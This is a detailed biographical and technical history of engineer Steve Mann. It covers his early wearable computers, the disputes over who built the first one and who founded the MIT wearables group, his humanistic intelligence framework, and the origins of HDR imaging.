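# Steve Mann's career, from early wearable computers to the University of Toronto

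## The first machines, and what counts as a wearable computer

Steve Mann, born in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1962, is a Canadian engineer and a professor at the University of Toronto. He builds wearable computers, cameras, and eyewear that alters what the wearer sees, and he coined the word "sousveillance" for ordinary people recording those in authority. He made his first body-worn electronics as a schoolboy, earned three degrees at McMaster University in Hamilton, and finished a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1997. Universities and magazines often call him the father of wearable computing, though others also have a claim to the title.

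A wearable computer is one that a person wears on the body and can use while moving about and doing other things. A laptop does not qualify because its owner has to stop and open it. In his doctoral thesis, *Personal Imaging*, Mann (1997) compared the portable computers of the day to an assistant whom one carries around in a closed trunk and lets out for short conversations. His own machines, a series he named WearComp, had to meet three conditions. The computer had to stay on and respond without a noticeable delay. It had to sit on the body or in the clothing, so that a shop that makes customers leave their bags at the counter would not ask for it. The wearer also had to control it, even while walking.

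A hearing aid meets most of these conditions and may well contain a processor, but few people would call it a computer, because it does one job and its wearer cannot give it another. A head-mounted display wired to a stationary computer does not qualify either, because the cable keeps the wearer close to the machine.

The word "computer" can be defined more or less strictly, and specialists had not settled on a definition when Mann finished his thesis. In March 1997 he helped to organise a two-day workshop on the subject, attended by 37 people from 21 organisations. Bass, Mann and colleagues (1997) reported in *Issues in Wearable Computing* that participants generally wanted machines that people could use in motion, with one or both hands free. The participants could not agree on which examples counted, and the organisers declined to propose a definition. Nearly all the rival claims to have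 built the first wearable computer depend on how the term is defined.

### A row of lamps, 1974

The machine Mann now presents as his first is a box of electronics on a strap, connected to a stick with 35 electric lamps. He showed it to Dag Spicer in December 2017, in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Mann* (2017), and said he had built it in 1974, when he was 12. It was meant to make radio and sound waves visible where they occur.

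A radio wave travels at the speed of light, so the device first has to take the motion out of it. It does this with a lock-in amplifier, an instrument that finds a weak signal by comparing it with a clean reference copy. In the simplest form the amplifier multiplies the two together and averages the result. Let the reference be cos(ωt), and let the wave that reaches an antenna at distance x from the transmitter be cos(ωt − kx), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Then

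cos(ωt) × cos(ωt − kx) = ½ cos(kx) + ½ cos(2ωt − kx)

The final term oscillates at twice the radio frequency and averages to zero. The remaining term, ½ cos(kx), depends only on the antenna's position, so the output stays constant while the antenna is still. Moving the antenna half a wavelength further from the transmitter, which is 15 centimetres for a one-gigahertz signal, can change the output from its highest value to its lowest.

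The lamps display this output as a picture. They stand in a row, and the size of the output determines how far along the row the light appears. When Mann swings the stick and antenna sideways together through a dark room, the bright point rises and falls as the antenna passes through crests and troughs. To an onlooker, or in a long-exposure photograph, the points blend into a wave that seems to hang in the air. Mann calls the device the Sequential Wave Imprinting Machine. He told Spicer that he got the idea from a broken oscilloscope whose spot would only move up and down. When he pushed the oscilloscope along his workbench with a sensor attached, the spot drew a waveform in space.

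The lamps could also map the view of a video camera. The amplifier picked up the camera's television signal, and a lamp glowed more brightly when it was in the camera's view, so sweeping the stick lit up the cone that the camera covered.

The 1974 date relies on Mann's own account, given 43 years later, though his 1997 thesis supports part of the story. In the thesis, Mann thanked Antonin Kimla for the stepping relays that went into his first wearable light-painting computer. Kimla is evidently the television repairman, called "Kimwell" in the museum's transcript, in whose shop Mann had volunteered as a boy. Mann called the earliest machine WearComp0, dated it only to the 1970s, and described it as an assembly of relays and motors for firing photographic lights in sequence. He did not mention radio waves in that description. The thesis is therefore evidence for a wearable light sequencer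 from the 1970s, but the evidence for the exact year and the wave pictures is much weaker.

The wearer could walk about with WearComp0, choose among several lamp patterns and adjust the gain. But Mann wrote in 1997 that it was "debatable" whether WearComp0 or its solid-state successor, WearComp1, "were really computers", since he had designed them specifically to control lights.

### The backpack rig

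Mann had no such doubt about WearComp2, for which he wired a 6502, the processor used in the Apple II, into a steel-framed backpack. Rhodes's *A brief history of wearable computing*, a timeline from MIT's wearable computing group, dates the machine to 1981, when Mann was still at school. The table of machines in the thesis also gives 1981, but captions elsewhere in the thesis describe a "1970s" computer with a display from 1980. Mann warned that he rebuilt his rigs constantly and that their dates cover a span of time, so the documents support only an approximate date of about 1980.

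The screen was a cathode-ray tube from a camera viewfinder, 1.5 inches across and heavy enough to need a well-fitted helmet. It showed either video or 12 lines of 40 capital letters. For input, Mann built push-button switches into the handle of a flash lamp, one for each finger and three for the thumb, and pressed them in combinations. Lead-acid batteries powered the system, and he saved his programs on audio cassettes. The machine had a BASIC interpreter, so he could write new programs on it, edit text and exchange messages by radio.

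Mann wanted all this for photography. In light-painting, the photographer walks through a dark scene with a flash and lights one part of it at a time. If the values in the pictures are proportional to the light, adding a picture of a house lit from the left to one of it lit from the right gives the picture with both lamps on. Mann could therefore take the exposures separately and combine them afterwards, as he did with four pictures in one example in the thesis. This approach later contributed to his work on high dynamic range imaging. He needed a computer he could carry with him because he had to operate the camera while walking around a landscape with a flash in one hand.

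WearComp2 fully meets the definition, including the strict reading of "computer", but it was inconvenient. Mann designed it for outdoor use, and its antennas made it difficult to get through doorways.

### Earlier devices

Two decades earlier, at MIT, the mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had built a computer to beat roulette. *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes an analog device with 12 transistors, the size of a cigarette pack. One man stood at the wheel and pressed switches in his shoes with his big toes to time first the rotor and then the ball. The computer played a repeating scale of eight tones, one for each eighth of the wheel. His partner, at the far end of the table, heard the tones through a tiny loudspeaker in one ear. When the ball passed the reference mark a second time, the first man pressed again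 and the tones stopped. The last tone indicated which section to bet on. The expected gain was 44 percent. In Las Vegas in the summer of 1961, the predictions worked, but the hair-thin speaker wires kept breaking. They kept the machine secret until 1966.

This was better than Mann's backpack for use on the move. It left both hands free, and Thorp recalled frightening only one bystander, when the loudspeaker slipped out of his ear. But the circuit did only one calculation. The wearer could set it for a particular wheel but could not make it do anything else.

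The Eudaemons, a group that included Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, built a machine closer to Mann's. In 1978 they put a digital roulette computer into a shoe. One of the group's future members had telephoned Thorp around 1969 and heard the details. According to Rhodes, the shoe computer ran on a 6502 with five kilobytes of memory. Mann's backpack computer used the same processor some two or three years later. The shoe computer ran a roulette program, though, and its toe switch was poorly suited to writing other programs.

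Ivan Sutherland's head-mounted display put computer graphics in front of the wearer's eyes long before Mann's helmet did. It is usually dated 1968, although Rhodes lists it under 1966. Half-silvered mirrors made a wireframe cube appear to float in the room. Most of the equipment hung from the ceiling, so the wearer had to stay under it.

Two lesser-known machines were aids for disabled people. Hubert Upton's eyeglasses of 1967 lit small lamps to show a lip-reader what type of sound a speaker was making. C. C. Collins's vest of 1977 reproduced the picture from a head-mounted camera on a blind wearer's skin as a grid of 1,024 points. The combination of a worn camera and worn processing therefore also existed before 1980.

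| Machine | Built | Usable while moving about | Wearer could write new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorp and Shannon's roulette computer | 1961 | Yes | No |
| Sutherland's display | 1966–68 | No | Computer not worn |
| Mann's lamp device | 1974, by his account | Yes | No |
| Eudaemons' shoe computer | 1978 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Mann's backpack rig, WearComp2 | About 1980 | Yes | Yes |

### "First" and "father"

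In *The Wearable Mann*, an interview for Wired News (Oakes 1998), Mann said that being first depends on the definition. If a wearable computer is a device into which one can enter instructions and then run them, he said, "as far as I know my rig was the first such one." The interview dates from the week of a symposium on wearable computers in Pittsburgh, whose proceedings include Thorp's paper, with "first wearable computer" in its title. Mann's narrower claim best fits the record, and nothing earlier in Rhodes's timeline contradicts it.

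In 2017 Mann made a larger claim, telling the Computer History Museum that the 1974 lamp device was the world's first wearable computer. This is hard to reconcile with his 1997 account of his earliest machines. If a special-purpose device counts, Thorp and Shannon were 13 years ahead of him. Guinness World Records' *First wearable computer* credits them with the first, as does *A Short History of Wearable Computers*, a list by Snow and DeVaul from Mann's old laboratory at MIT.

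Mann's own faculty page, the University of Toronto's *Prof. Steve Mann, PhD (MIT '97), P. Eng. (Ontario), FIEEE*, traces the title "father of wearable computing" to the International Solid-State Circuits Conference of February 2000, a meeting of the engineering society IEEE. Woodward Yang of Harvard, who moderated a panel there, called Mann the father of the wearable computer and the conference's first virtual panelist. Mann's departmental biography at the University of Toronto cites the same conference. Diehl (2024) repeated the phrase for the MIT Media Lab in *Alum Steve Mann receives 2025 IEEE Consumer Electronics Award*, as did Thomas Coughlin in a Forbes article that MIT News summarised. It also appears in a 2025 profile, ISPR's *The accidental engineer who conjured up Extended Reality*.

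A moderator's compliment in an introduction is not evidence of who came first, however often it is repeated. The phrase "father of wearable computing" also appears in the web address of Engadget's *Gaming the system* (2013), an article about Thorp. The title is easier to defend as a judgement of Mann's influence. Thorp and Shannon dropped their project after 1961 and kept it secret for five years, while Mann went on building machines, wore them daily, published instructions for making one in 1995 and helped to start the field's symposium.

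### McMaster and the chirplet transform

Mann earned a bachelor's in physics (1986), a bachelor's in electrical engineering (1989) and a master's in electrical engineering (1991) from McMaster, according to the title page of his thesis. Some later biographies date the first and last degrees a year later, but the title page is older and the safer source. He kept building wearables throughout his studies. For an undergraduate project under Max Wong, he designed a radio link between two of them so that a photographer and an assistant could work together. Neither computer could store a program, so each had to start up from a mainframe and stay on until it was back at the mainframe.

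Mann credits his master's adviser, Simon Haykin, with his love of "Radar Vision". He developed the chirplet transform at McMaster. A chirp is a wave whose frequency rises or falls, as in many bird calls. Fourier analysis, the standard way to break down a signal, treats it as a sum of endless waves, each with a constant frequency. The wavelet transform uses short pieces of waves, and the chirplet transform uses short pieces of chirps.

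His favourite illustration is a photograph taken along a railway line. The ties are evenly spaced on the ground, but in the picture they get closer together towards the horizon. With a level camera, a tie that is n intervals away appears below the horizon at a distance proportional to 1/n. If the nearest tie is 12 centimetres below the horizon on a print, the next three are at 6, 4 and 3 centimetres, so the gaps shrink from 6 centimetres to 2 to 1. Because the spacing changes, the pattern fits a single chirp rather than a single frequency.

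For a signal that varies over time, the simplest chirplet is a brief burst whose frequency at time t is f + ct, where c is the rate at which the frequency rises. The transform compares the signal with bursts of different positions, lengths, starting frequencies and rates, and records how well each one matches. When c is zero, every burst has a constant frequency.

This suits radar, where an approaching object shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where v is its speed and λ the radar's wavelength. At constant speed the shift is a steady tone; if the object accelerates at a rate a, the tone becomes a chirp with c = 2a/λ. Pieces of iceberg the size of a grand piano, which are a danger to ships, bob in the waves, so the frequency of their echoes rises and falls. Mann told the Computer History Museum that his method found such fragments better than any other and that existing radars could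 not detect them, but he gave no detection rates. He said that chirps had been in use for years, and claimed to have built the first mathematical transform out of them.

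## The MIT Media Lab and the 1997 thesis

After his master's degree, Mann could have worked as a radar engineer. Instead, he applied to only one doctoral programme, at the MIT Media Lab. He told the Computer History Museum that he did so because he wanted to continue what he had loved doing as a child. His application included photographs of his wearable computer and pictures he had made with it.

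In the same interview he put his time at MIT at roughly 1992 to 1996, but the evidence that he arrived in 1991 is stronger. Two conference biographies, ISEA Archives' *Steve Mann* and InfoconDB's *Steve Mann*, give that year, although both probably rely on information from Mann and so count as one source. His thesis also supports 1991. In it he thanked Hewlett-Packard's laboratories for supporting his doctoral work for "six long years", and he submitted it on 8 August 1997. Its title page is dated September.

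### A computer at the far end of a radio link

Mann wanted a computer to change what he saw as he walked around, but no computer he could carry was fast enough. WearComp5, his machine of the early 1990s, had a 33-megahertz 80486 processor and a display of 640 by 480 pixels. At 30 frames a second, video of that size has about 9 million pixels per second, so the processor had fewer than four clock cycles for each pixel. He therefore had larger computers elsewhere process the images and connected to them by radio.

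One or two cameras on Mann's head filmed the scene in front of him. A microwave transmitter on his body sent the video to remote computers, which altered each frame, for instance by enlarging part of it or adding text. A second transmitter sent the altered video back over a lower-quality radio link, and he watched it on small screens in front of his eyes. The outgoing video needed the better link because interference would have disrupted the computers' calculations, whereas a person can make sense of a slightly snowy picture.

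The distance added almost no delay. Radio waves cover a kilometre in about 3 microseconds, and one frame of video lasts 33 milliseconds, so any delay the wearer noticed came from the processing. In his thesis, Mann described the arrangement as a way of "simulating a future generation of WearComp". It let him find out what it was like to live with a fast wearable computer before anyone could build one. WearComp7, from the second half of the decade, had its own signal-processing chips.

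Microwaves travel in nearly straight lines and buildings block them, so a person walking the streets needs a receiver high up. Mann told the museum that he first put an antenna on the roof of the Media Lab and later moved it to the Green Building, an MIT tower that he called the tallest in the city. From there a microwave link relayed the signals to the Media Lab's roof, and a coaxial cable ran down the outside of the building to a rack of equipment in his office. This gave him coverage of most of the city when he could not buy such a service.

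Mann also applied to the New England Spectrum Management Council for 100 kilohertz of radio spectrum for a "community of cyborgs". An analogue television channel in North America uses 6 megahertz, 60 times as much. The allocation would have suited text and still pictures, but not live video for several people at once.

The weak point was the wireless link, which an elevator was enough to break. In Mann's most immersive set-up, the wearer saw only the screens, so losing the signal could leave him unable to see.

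### Pictures on the web

By June 1994 Mann was sending pictures from his head-worn camera to his web page. The date comes from a footnote in his thesis about a bicycle trip with his adviser, Rosalind Picard. They got lost while he was transmitting, and their conversations led to the idea of using the pictures to find the way back. The footnote is good evidence because Mann was explaining the origin of the navigation idea and had no need to give an early date.

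Mann used the method in shopping complexes. As he walked in, the apparatus sent a series of pictures to the page, and if he lost his way, he called them up on his display and retraced his steps. Friends with wearable web browsers could follow the same trail to catch up with him.

The web also made Mann's pictures harder to seize or destroy. Anyone who seizes an ordinary camera gets the film or tape inside it. In *Humanistic Intelligence*, an essay for the Ars Electronica festival, Mann (1997) pointed out that people in several countries could copy his pictures as they arrived. He chose not to know how many copies existed, so nobody could force him to destroy them all.

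### The February 1997 article

In February 1997, the IEEE magazine *Computer* published Mann's "Wearable Computing: A First Step Toward Personal Imaging". Joe Paradiso had suggested that he write a first-person account of his early machines, and Mann later incorporated the article into his thesis. He proposed that people wear their computers as they wear clothes, with a screen in front of the eyes and a camera that shares the wearer's point of view. One such machine could replace a telephone, pager, watch, music player and camera, and could also serve as a counterweight to surveillance cameras.

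One of his examples was a virtual name tag that stays on a person's face. The computer recognises the face and draws a label on it. It then compares each new frame with the one before, works out how the view has shifted, and moves the label to match. Mann demonstrated this with a cashier and a shopping list. When he turned his head to the right, the list slid left on his screen along with her. After she had left the picture, the computer could still track where the list belonged from the counters, walls and ceiling lights. The method relies on the person standing still, so if the cashier had walked away while out of view, the list would have stayed where she had been.

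Mann also proposed an aid for people with poor eyesight. A filter rearranges the camera's picture to suit the wearer's vision, and the wearer looks at the result instead of the scene. A related device was meant to help memory by freezing frames for a moment. With a shutter speed of 1/10,000 of a second, Mann could read the lettering on the tyres of cars moving at certain speeds, because the wheels returned to the same position from one frame to the next. He also found that he remembered people better after seeing them in frozen frames. He was the only subject, and he reported no test of this effect.

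For personal safety, Mann suggested that the computer divide the wearer's heart rate by the rate of footsteps. Someone walking normally might have a heart rate of 90 and take 100 steps a minute, a ratio of 0.9. If a robber stopped him, his heart rate might rise to 130 while his steps fell to 10 a minute, raising the ratio to 13. The computer would then alert friends and relatives. But the ratio also rises sharply whenever the wearer sits down. Mann offered it only as a rough indication, and he preferred alerting friends to alerting the police partly because he expected false alarms.

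Mann answered the objection that people would come to depend on such a machine by saying that they already depend on what they wear. He quoted a passage about clothes and other prostheses that become, over the years, so much a part of a person that taking them away does violence to the body. He counted his own dependence as a success because it showed that the apparatus had become part of him.

Unlike clothes, Mann's equipment ran on batteries and altered his eyesight. After long use of a version with one camera, he began to lose his perception of depth, and he had "flashbacks" of the flat view when he was not wearing the equipment. He also welcomed this effect, because it gave him the idea of using a fingertip as a pointer on the screen.

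### Who founded the MIT group

Mann told the Computer History Museum that he had founded the MIT Wearable Computing Project "as its first member". He also quoted Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's director, as saying, "Steve Mann founded a new discipline." Because the quotation comes from Mann himself, some twenty years after he left MIT, it is weak evidence of Negroponte's exact words. Even if it is accurate, it is about a field of research and doesn't establish who set up the group. In the more careful account in his InfoconDB biography, Mann founded what later became the project. That fits a student who arrived with his own equipment and whom others then joined.

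Some accounts call Thad Starner, a fellow student who is now a professor at Georgia Tech, a co-founder. The best early support is Grossman's newspaper article *Ready to wear* (1997), which describes the two men as the pair who began walking around MIT in headsets in the early 1990s. Mann wanted a photographer's assistant and kept a camera running, while Starner wanted "a better brain" and took notes on everyone he met. According to Georgia Tech's *Former MIT ‘Borgs’ Still Back Wearable Technology* (2012), Starner began wearing a computer regularly in 1993, about two years after Mann arrived. Only Grossman pairs the two men, and neither source describes the founding of a group.

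Starner also has a claim based on hardware. He and Doug Platt designed the Lizzy in 1992 or 1993, and Snow and DeVaul call it "the first MIT general-purpose wearable". The group's website, MIT Media Lab's *Wearables*, names Starner alone as the designer. The Lizzy used PC/104 boards, a standard type of small, stackable computer board. Its owner wore it around the waist and used it with a head-mounted display and a one-handed keyboard called the Twiddler.

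Mann's backpack rig was also general-purpose and about a decade older, but he built it in Ontario, so it does not contradict a claim about MIT. His WearComp5 and WearComp6 might contradict it, since he built both while the Lizzy was being developed or soon afterwards. Mann dated them only to the "early 1990s", which is too vague to show whether they do.

Mann's and Starner's work also overlapped. In 1995 Mann put a guide to building WearComp6, another PC/104 machine, on the group's website. He wrote in the thesis that Starner had since "appropriated" it and added instructions for a different display. The web address he gave for the new version is the Lizzy's assembly page, so many people who built a Lizzy may have followed directions that were partly Mann's. Starner also helped Mann get his finger-tracking software running.

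Alex Pentland was a Media Lab professor but not Mann's adviser. According to the MIT Media Lab, he presented dance and performance pieces about wearable computing at a conference in Hollywood in February 1998. Snow and DeVaul list him among the makers of MIThril, a later wearable computer. These roles make him a senior figure in the group's work, but they are not evidence that he founded the group.

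In June 1998 the Associated Press report *Researchers Push Limits of Humanity* introduced the MIT group as Starner, Bradley Rhodes and Leonard Foner, and did not mention Mann. He had finished his doctorate by then, so the omission has little bearing on who started the group. Nobody seems to have documented a formal founding, but the record best supports Mann as the first member and Starner as the designer of the machine most closely associated with the group.

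### The thesis

Picard supervised *Personal Imaging*. Mann wrote that Picard let him follow his own interests, while many professors would have wanted help with theirs. The other readers were Berthold Horn, a machine vision specialist, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. The library record, listed under Mann, places the thesis in the Program in Media Arts and Sciences, then part of MIT's School of Architecture and Planning.

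The thesis is half engineering and half art. The early chapters treat the camera as an instrument for measuring light and give the mathematics for combining pictures. A middle chapter describes eyewear that alters what the wearer sees. The last chapters cover documentary film, a manifesto and a series of performances in shops. One appendix is a form for people who wanted Mann to erase pictures of them or their shop, with fields for a social security number and a right thumbprint.

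Mann wrote most of the thesis on his own wearable computers, often while walking or standing in line at the bank. When the power failed across much of the city on the evening before the deadline, he had charged batteries. By the final stretch, however, hours of wearing the equipment had strained his eyes and neck, so he worked at his kitchen table on an ordinary terminal plugged into a computer that was sewn into an undergarment hanging in the closet. He is more candid in the appendix on how he wrote the thesis than in the concluding chapter, where he says the apparatus met all his criteria, including one he had proposed to meet by making it comfortable.

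### Humanistic intelligence

All of this, for Mann, came under a broader idea that he called humanistic intelligence. The thesis glossary describes it as "personal connected (networked) intelligence amplification that embraces humanistic ideals". The precise definition has three criteria, each with two parts:

- **Ephemeral:** The machine responds without a delay that the user can notice. Its controls also stay the same for so many years that using it takes no more thought than moving a hand.
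- **Eudaemonic:** Other people do not see the machine as a separate object, and the user comes to regard it as part of himself or herself.
- **Existential:** The user has as much control over the machine as is reasonably possible, and the machine keeps the user informed of what it is doing.

Mann's conditions for WearComp are these criteria applied to a particular machine. The help can also come from a person, such as a friend who watches through the wearer's camera and sends advice to the screen.

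Autonomous artificial intelligence does not meet the definition because it leaves the person out. Mann's 1997 essay contrasted "smart rooms" and "smart toilets" with "smart people". The aim was to make a person more intelligent, with the machine as a kind of prosthesis. *The body electric* (2011), an article in The Varsity, a student newspaper at the University of Toronto, used a bus to explain the difference. An autonomous system drives the bus itself, whereas Mann hoped for a human driver with an implanted chip that sharpens his attention.

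Ordinary tools fail to qualify for other reasons. A hammer does no computing, and a laptop fails for the same reason it isn't a wearable computer.

A radar system that Mann built into his clothing is a clear example of humanistic intelligence, because it sensed and calculated continuously while he decided whether to turn around when someone approached from behind. It sent out waves at about 24 gigahertz, and a person walking up behind him at 1.5 metres a second would have shifted the echo by roughly 240 hertz. The circuit could tell approaching objects from receding ones, and it drove vibrating pads against his back. He felt a faint pressure when the person was 20 or 30 metres away, on the left or right depending on the person's position, and it grew as the person came closer.

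A camcorder with automatic exposure is a borderline case. It sets the exposure, but the viewfinder shows the result at once and the user can override it. Mann gave this as a simple example of a machine that leaves its user in control, so it meets the existential criterion. It fails the eudaemonic one because people take it out to film and then put it away, and don't regard it as part of the body. If someone wore it all day, as Mann in effect did, it would meet both criteria.

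His example of a violation was a device that gives prisoners painful shocks by remote control. It is on the body and responds quickly, but someone else controls it. In an essay from the same year, Mann described wiring his own clothes to shock him whenever he lost his internet connection, which let him tell anyone who asked him to step into an elevator that it would hurt. The hardware is much the same in both cases, but they differ under the definition because Mann chose his device and could take it off.

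In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, Mann (2016) illustrated the need to keep the user informed with a light switch he had built as an art installation. Each press is meant to toggle the light, but the light responds only after three to five seconds, and the switch ignores about one press in ten. If someone trying to turn the light on sees nothing happen and presses again, both presses register 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the light ends up off. It stays on only if exactly one press registers, which happens 18 percent of the time. Pressing once and waiting works 90 percent of the time, but the switch gives no sign that the user should wait.

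### The 2013 paper

In 2013 Mann, Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published "The Society of Intelligent Veillance" as part of an IEEE conference in Toronto. Mann was the conference's general chair and, according to Technology and Society, Minsky was its keynote speaker. In his 2016 article, Mann quotes the paper's definition of humanistic intelligence as intelligence that comes from putting a person inside a computer's feedback loop, so that the two are inseparable.

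This definition is shorter and looser than the one from 1997. It keeps the close bond between person and machine but does not explicitly require that the user be in charge. Read literally, it might include the prisoner's device, since a prisoner who changes his behaviour to avoid shocks is also in a feedback loop. Mann restored part of the requirement in 2016 by adding that the person and the machine must be able to sense each other.

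The 2013 definition is also more ambitious than the thesis. It includes a prediction that once a wearable computer's intelligence matches the brain's, the combination will produce superhuman intelligence in a single "cyborg" being. In the thesis, the computer could be "relatively un-intelligent" because the wearer supplied the judgement.

The term, the criteria and the contrast with artificial intelligence all appeared in print in 1997, in a thesis and an essay by Mann alone. The thesis introduces the idea with the words "I define". But Mann later told the Computer History Museum that he and Minsky had developed the framework together and that the three authors had introduced the concept in the 2013 paper. His University of Toronto departmental biography, *Mann, Steve*, credits all three with creating the discipline.

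Minsky may well have contributed, since he was a reader of the thesis and Mann thanked him and Horn for criticism that shaped his thinking. The evidence for a founding role for Kurzweil is much weaker. The acknowledgements thank dozens of people over several pages, including librarians, radio amateurs and a high-school mathematics teacher, but do not mention Kurzweil.

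## How HDR imaging and the EyeTap work

A welding arc is dangerous to look at directly, but a visor dark enough to make it safe hides the metal around it. Mann worked on two technologies that together address this problem, and much of the mathematics is in his 1997 thesis. High dynamic range (HDR) imaging combines pictures taken at different exposures to record a wider range of brightness than one picture can hold. The EyeTap is eyewear that diverts the light heading for the eye into a camera and replaces it with light that a computer has processed.

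### Why one exposure is not enough

A digital camera measures the light that reaches each point of its sensor and stores it as a number, usually from 0 to 255. Above a certain amount of light, the number stays at 255, which photographers call clipping. At the dark end, the camera rounds different brightness levels to the same low number, and electrical noise hides the remaining differences. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the highlights but loses more of it in the shadows.

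In his US patent *Method and apparatus for producing digital images having extended dynamic ranges*, Mann (1998) gave the example of a person in front of a bright window. If the photographer exposes for the person, the window comes out as a white shape, but exposing for the view outside turns the person into a silhouette. Photographers often took such a scene at several exposures and kept the best one, whereas Mann's method combines them all. It works out how the camera turns light into numbers, converts the numbers back into estimates of the light, and averages the results, giving each picture more weight where the camera was more sensitive.

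### Finding the camera's response

The conversion is not easy because pixel values are seldom proportional to the light. Debevec and Malik explained in *Recovering High Dynamic Range Radiance Maps from Photographs* (1997) that most digital cameras of the time altered the sensor's readings before storing them, partly to imitate film and partly to fit 12-bit measurements into 8 bits, so a pixel with twice the value of another had probably not received twice the light.

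Let q be the light that a point on the sensor receives in one picture, and f(q) the number the camera records for it. In a second picture with k times the exposure, the same point receives kq and the camera records f(kq). The photographer knows k but neither q nor f. The two pictures do, however, supply thousands of pairs of numbers, f(q) and f(kq), one pair for each point. The function g that turns the first number of a pair into the second satisfies

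g(f(q)) = f(kq)

Mann later called relations of this kind comparametric equations. They are useful because one can find g directly from the pictures and then work out f from g.

Mann set out a way of doing this one step at a time. Suppose the second picture has four times the exposure of the first, and a dark point has the value 16 in the first picture and 32 in the second. If the point received an unknown amount of light q₀ in the first picture, it received 4q₀ in the second, so the camera records 4q₀ as 32. A different point that has the value 32 in the first picture must therefore have received 4q₀ there and 16q₀ in the second picture, where its value is 64. Another step links 128 to 64q₀. The values double whenever the light quadruples, so they are proportional to the square root of the light, and g doubles its input.

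The starting amount q₀ remains unknown. A single light meter reading would supply it, but the pictures can be combined without it. The procedure also gives only scattered points on the response curve, four in this example, and someone has to draw a smooth curve through them. A smaller exposure ratio gives more points.

Real pictures are noisy, so points with the value 32 in one picture have a spread of values in the other. Mann therefore also used a cross histogram, a table that counts how often each value in the first picture coincides with each value in the second. The counts form a fuzzy ridge along the curve of g. He could estimate the curve crudely from the largest count in each row, or more reliably by using each row's average and requiring the curve never to fall.

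A formula for the response makes the job easier. The patent gives one for the steep middle part of a film's response, f(q) = α + βq^γ, where γ describes the contrast. Substituting kq for q gives

g(f) = α + k^γ (f − α)

which is a straight line with slope k^γ. In the example above the slope is 2 and k is 4, so γ is ½, which is the square root again.

### Combining the pictures

Mann took the weights from the slope of the response curve when the curve is plotted against the logarithm of the exposure. He called this slope the certainty function. Where the curve is steep, a small change in light produces a large change in the recorded number, so the number gives a good estimate of the light. The curve is flat where the camera has clipped, so the weight there is zero.

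A camera whose sensor values are proportional to light, up to 255, could photograph a scene twice, first with an exposure of 1 and then with an exposure of 1/16. One point in the scene has a brightness of 10 units and another has a brightness of 2,000.

| Brightness of point | Value at exposure 1 | Value at exposure 1/16 | Light implied by first picture | Light implied by second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
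| 10 | 10 | 1 (rounded from 0.625) | 10 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 255 (clipped) | 125 | 255 or more | 2,000 |

Only the second picture can be used to recover the bright point, where 125 × 16 gives 2,000. The first picture gives the right answer for the dark point. Someone with only the second picture would multiply 1 by 16 and get 16 for the dark point, an error of 60 percent. They would also get 16 for any other point between 8 and 24 units, because all of them round to 1.

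A plain average of the two estimates for the dark point would be 13. For a sensor of this type, the certainty function is proportional to the recorded number, so the weights are 10 and 1 and the weighted average is (10 × 10 + 1 × 16) / 11, or about 10.5. *Estimation-theoretic approach to dynamic range enhancement using multiple exposures* (Robertson, Borman and Stevenson, 2003) also multiplies each weight by the square of the exposure time. This favours long exposures more strongly and brings the estimate to 10.002.

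The combined picture covers brightnesses from 1 to about 4,000, compared with a maximum of 255 for a single exposure. Its values no longer have to be whole numbers, which is why Mann and Picard (1995) called it "undigital" in *BEING 'UNDIGITAL' with digital cameras*. Ordinary screens cannot display such a range, so a further step has to compress it. For a welder, that means darkening the arc and lightening the metal until both are visible.

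The HDR method assumes that each pixel shows the same point of the scene in every picture. For pictures from a moving camera, Mann developed a stitching method called "video orbits", which finds the change of perspective that best lines up one picture with the next, without matching individual features. The alignment is exact when the camera only turns or zooms, or when the subject is flat. A camera with automatic exposure adjusts as it pans from a window to a dark corner, so the overlapping frames supply the different exposures that the HDR method needs.

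### Did Mann invent HDR?

Profiles of Mann often credit him with inventing HDR imaging. His earliest paper on it, "Compositing Multiple Pictures of the Same Scene", appeared in the proceedings of an imaging conference in May 1993. His paper with Picard followed in May 1995. He applied for US patent 5,828,793 on 6 May 1996, and the patent office granted it to MIT on 27 October 1998.

Photographers were already combining exposures in the 1850s by printing from several negatives. In the early 1960s Charles Wyckoff devised a film with three layers, all sensitive to the same colours but at very different speeds, from ISO 2 to about 600. Processing gave each layer its own colour, so one frame held three separate black-and-white exposures. Mann, who discussed the film in his patent, put its range at about a hundred million to one.

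Others had also done it digitally. The US patent *Exposure control system for an electronic imaging camera having increased dynamic range* describes a camera that takes a short exposure and a long one, converts each to 8-bit numbers and adds them together. Look-up tables determine how much each exposure contributes, so that dark areas come from the long exposure and bright areas from the short one, with a gradual change in between. This is recognisably HDR imaging, and the patent's number places it in 1987, six years before Mann's first paper.

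Kodak also applied for a patent in June 1992, eleven months before Mann's conference paper, but it came out only in May 1994. In *Method and apparatus for extending the dynamic range of an electronic imaging system*, Tsai (1994) started with a normally exposed picture and replaced the badly exposed pixels. Pixels with values below 25 were replaced with those from a longer exposure, and pixels above 230 with those from a shorter one, rescaling the values to match.

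The best-known endorsement of Mann's priority is by Robertson and colleagues, who wrote that the first report of digitally combining pictures to improve dynamic range "appears to be" his 1993 paper. Their wording is deliberately tentative, and their references include no patents. Mann's paper was narrowly the earliest of the research papers they compared. Madden's *Extended Intensity Range Imaging*, a University of Pennsylvania report, is dated 17 December 1993. Robertson and colleagues also noted that Mann's 1993 paper lacks algorithmic detail, which Mann and Picard supplied two years later.

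The documents best support Mann's claim to the part of HDR imaging that recovers the camera's response from the pictures themselves and then uses its slope to weight them. The 1987 camera relied on tables prepared for its own sensor, and Tsai and Madden assumed that pixel values were proportional to light. Mann and Picard's method did not require knowing the camera's response in advance, so it also worked on a scan of an unknown type of film.

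Even this part soon had a better version. Debevec and Malik treated the response as a list of 256 unknown values, one for each possible pixel value, and solved for all of them at once. If a point of brightness E has the value Z after an exposure time t, then

ln f⁻¹(Z) = ln E + ln t

Fifty points in 11 photographs give 550 such equations with 306 unknowns, which are the 256 values and the brightness of each of the 50 points. The computer looks for the values that come closest to satisfying all the equations while keeping the curve smooth. This method uses all the measurements together, whereas in Mann's chain of steps an error in one step carries over into the next.

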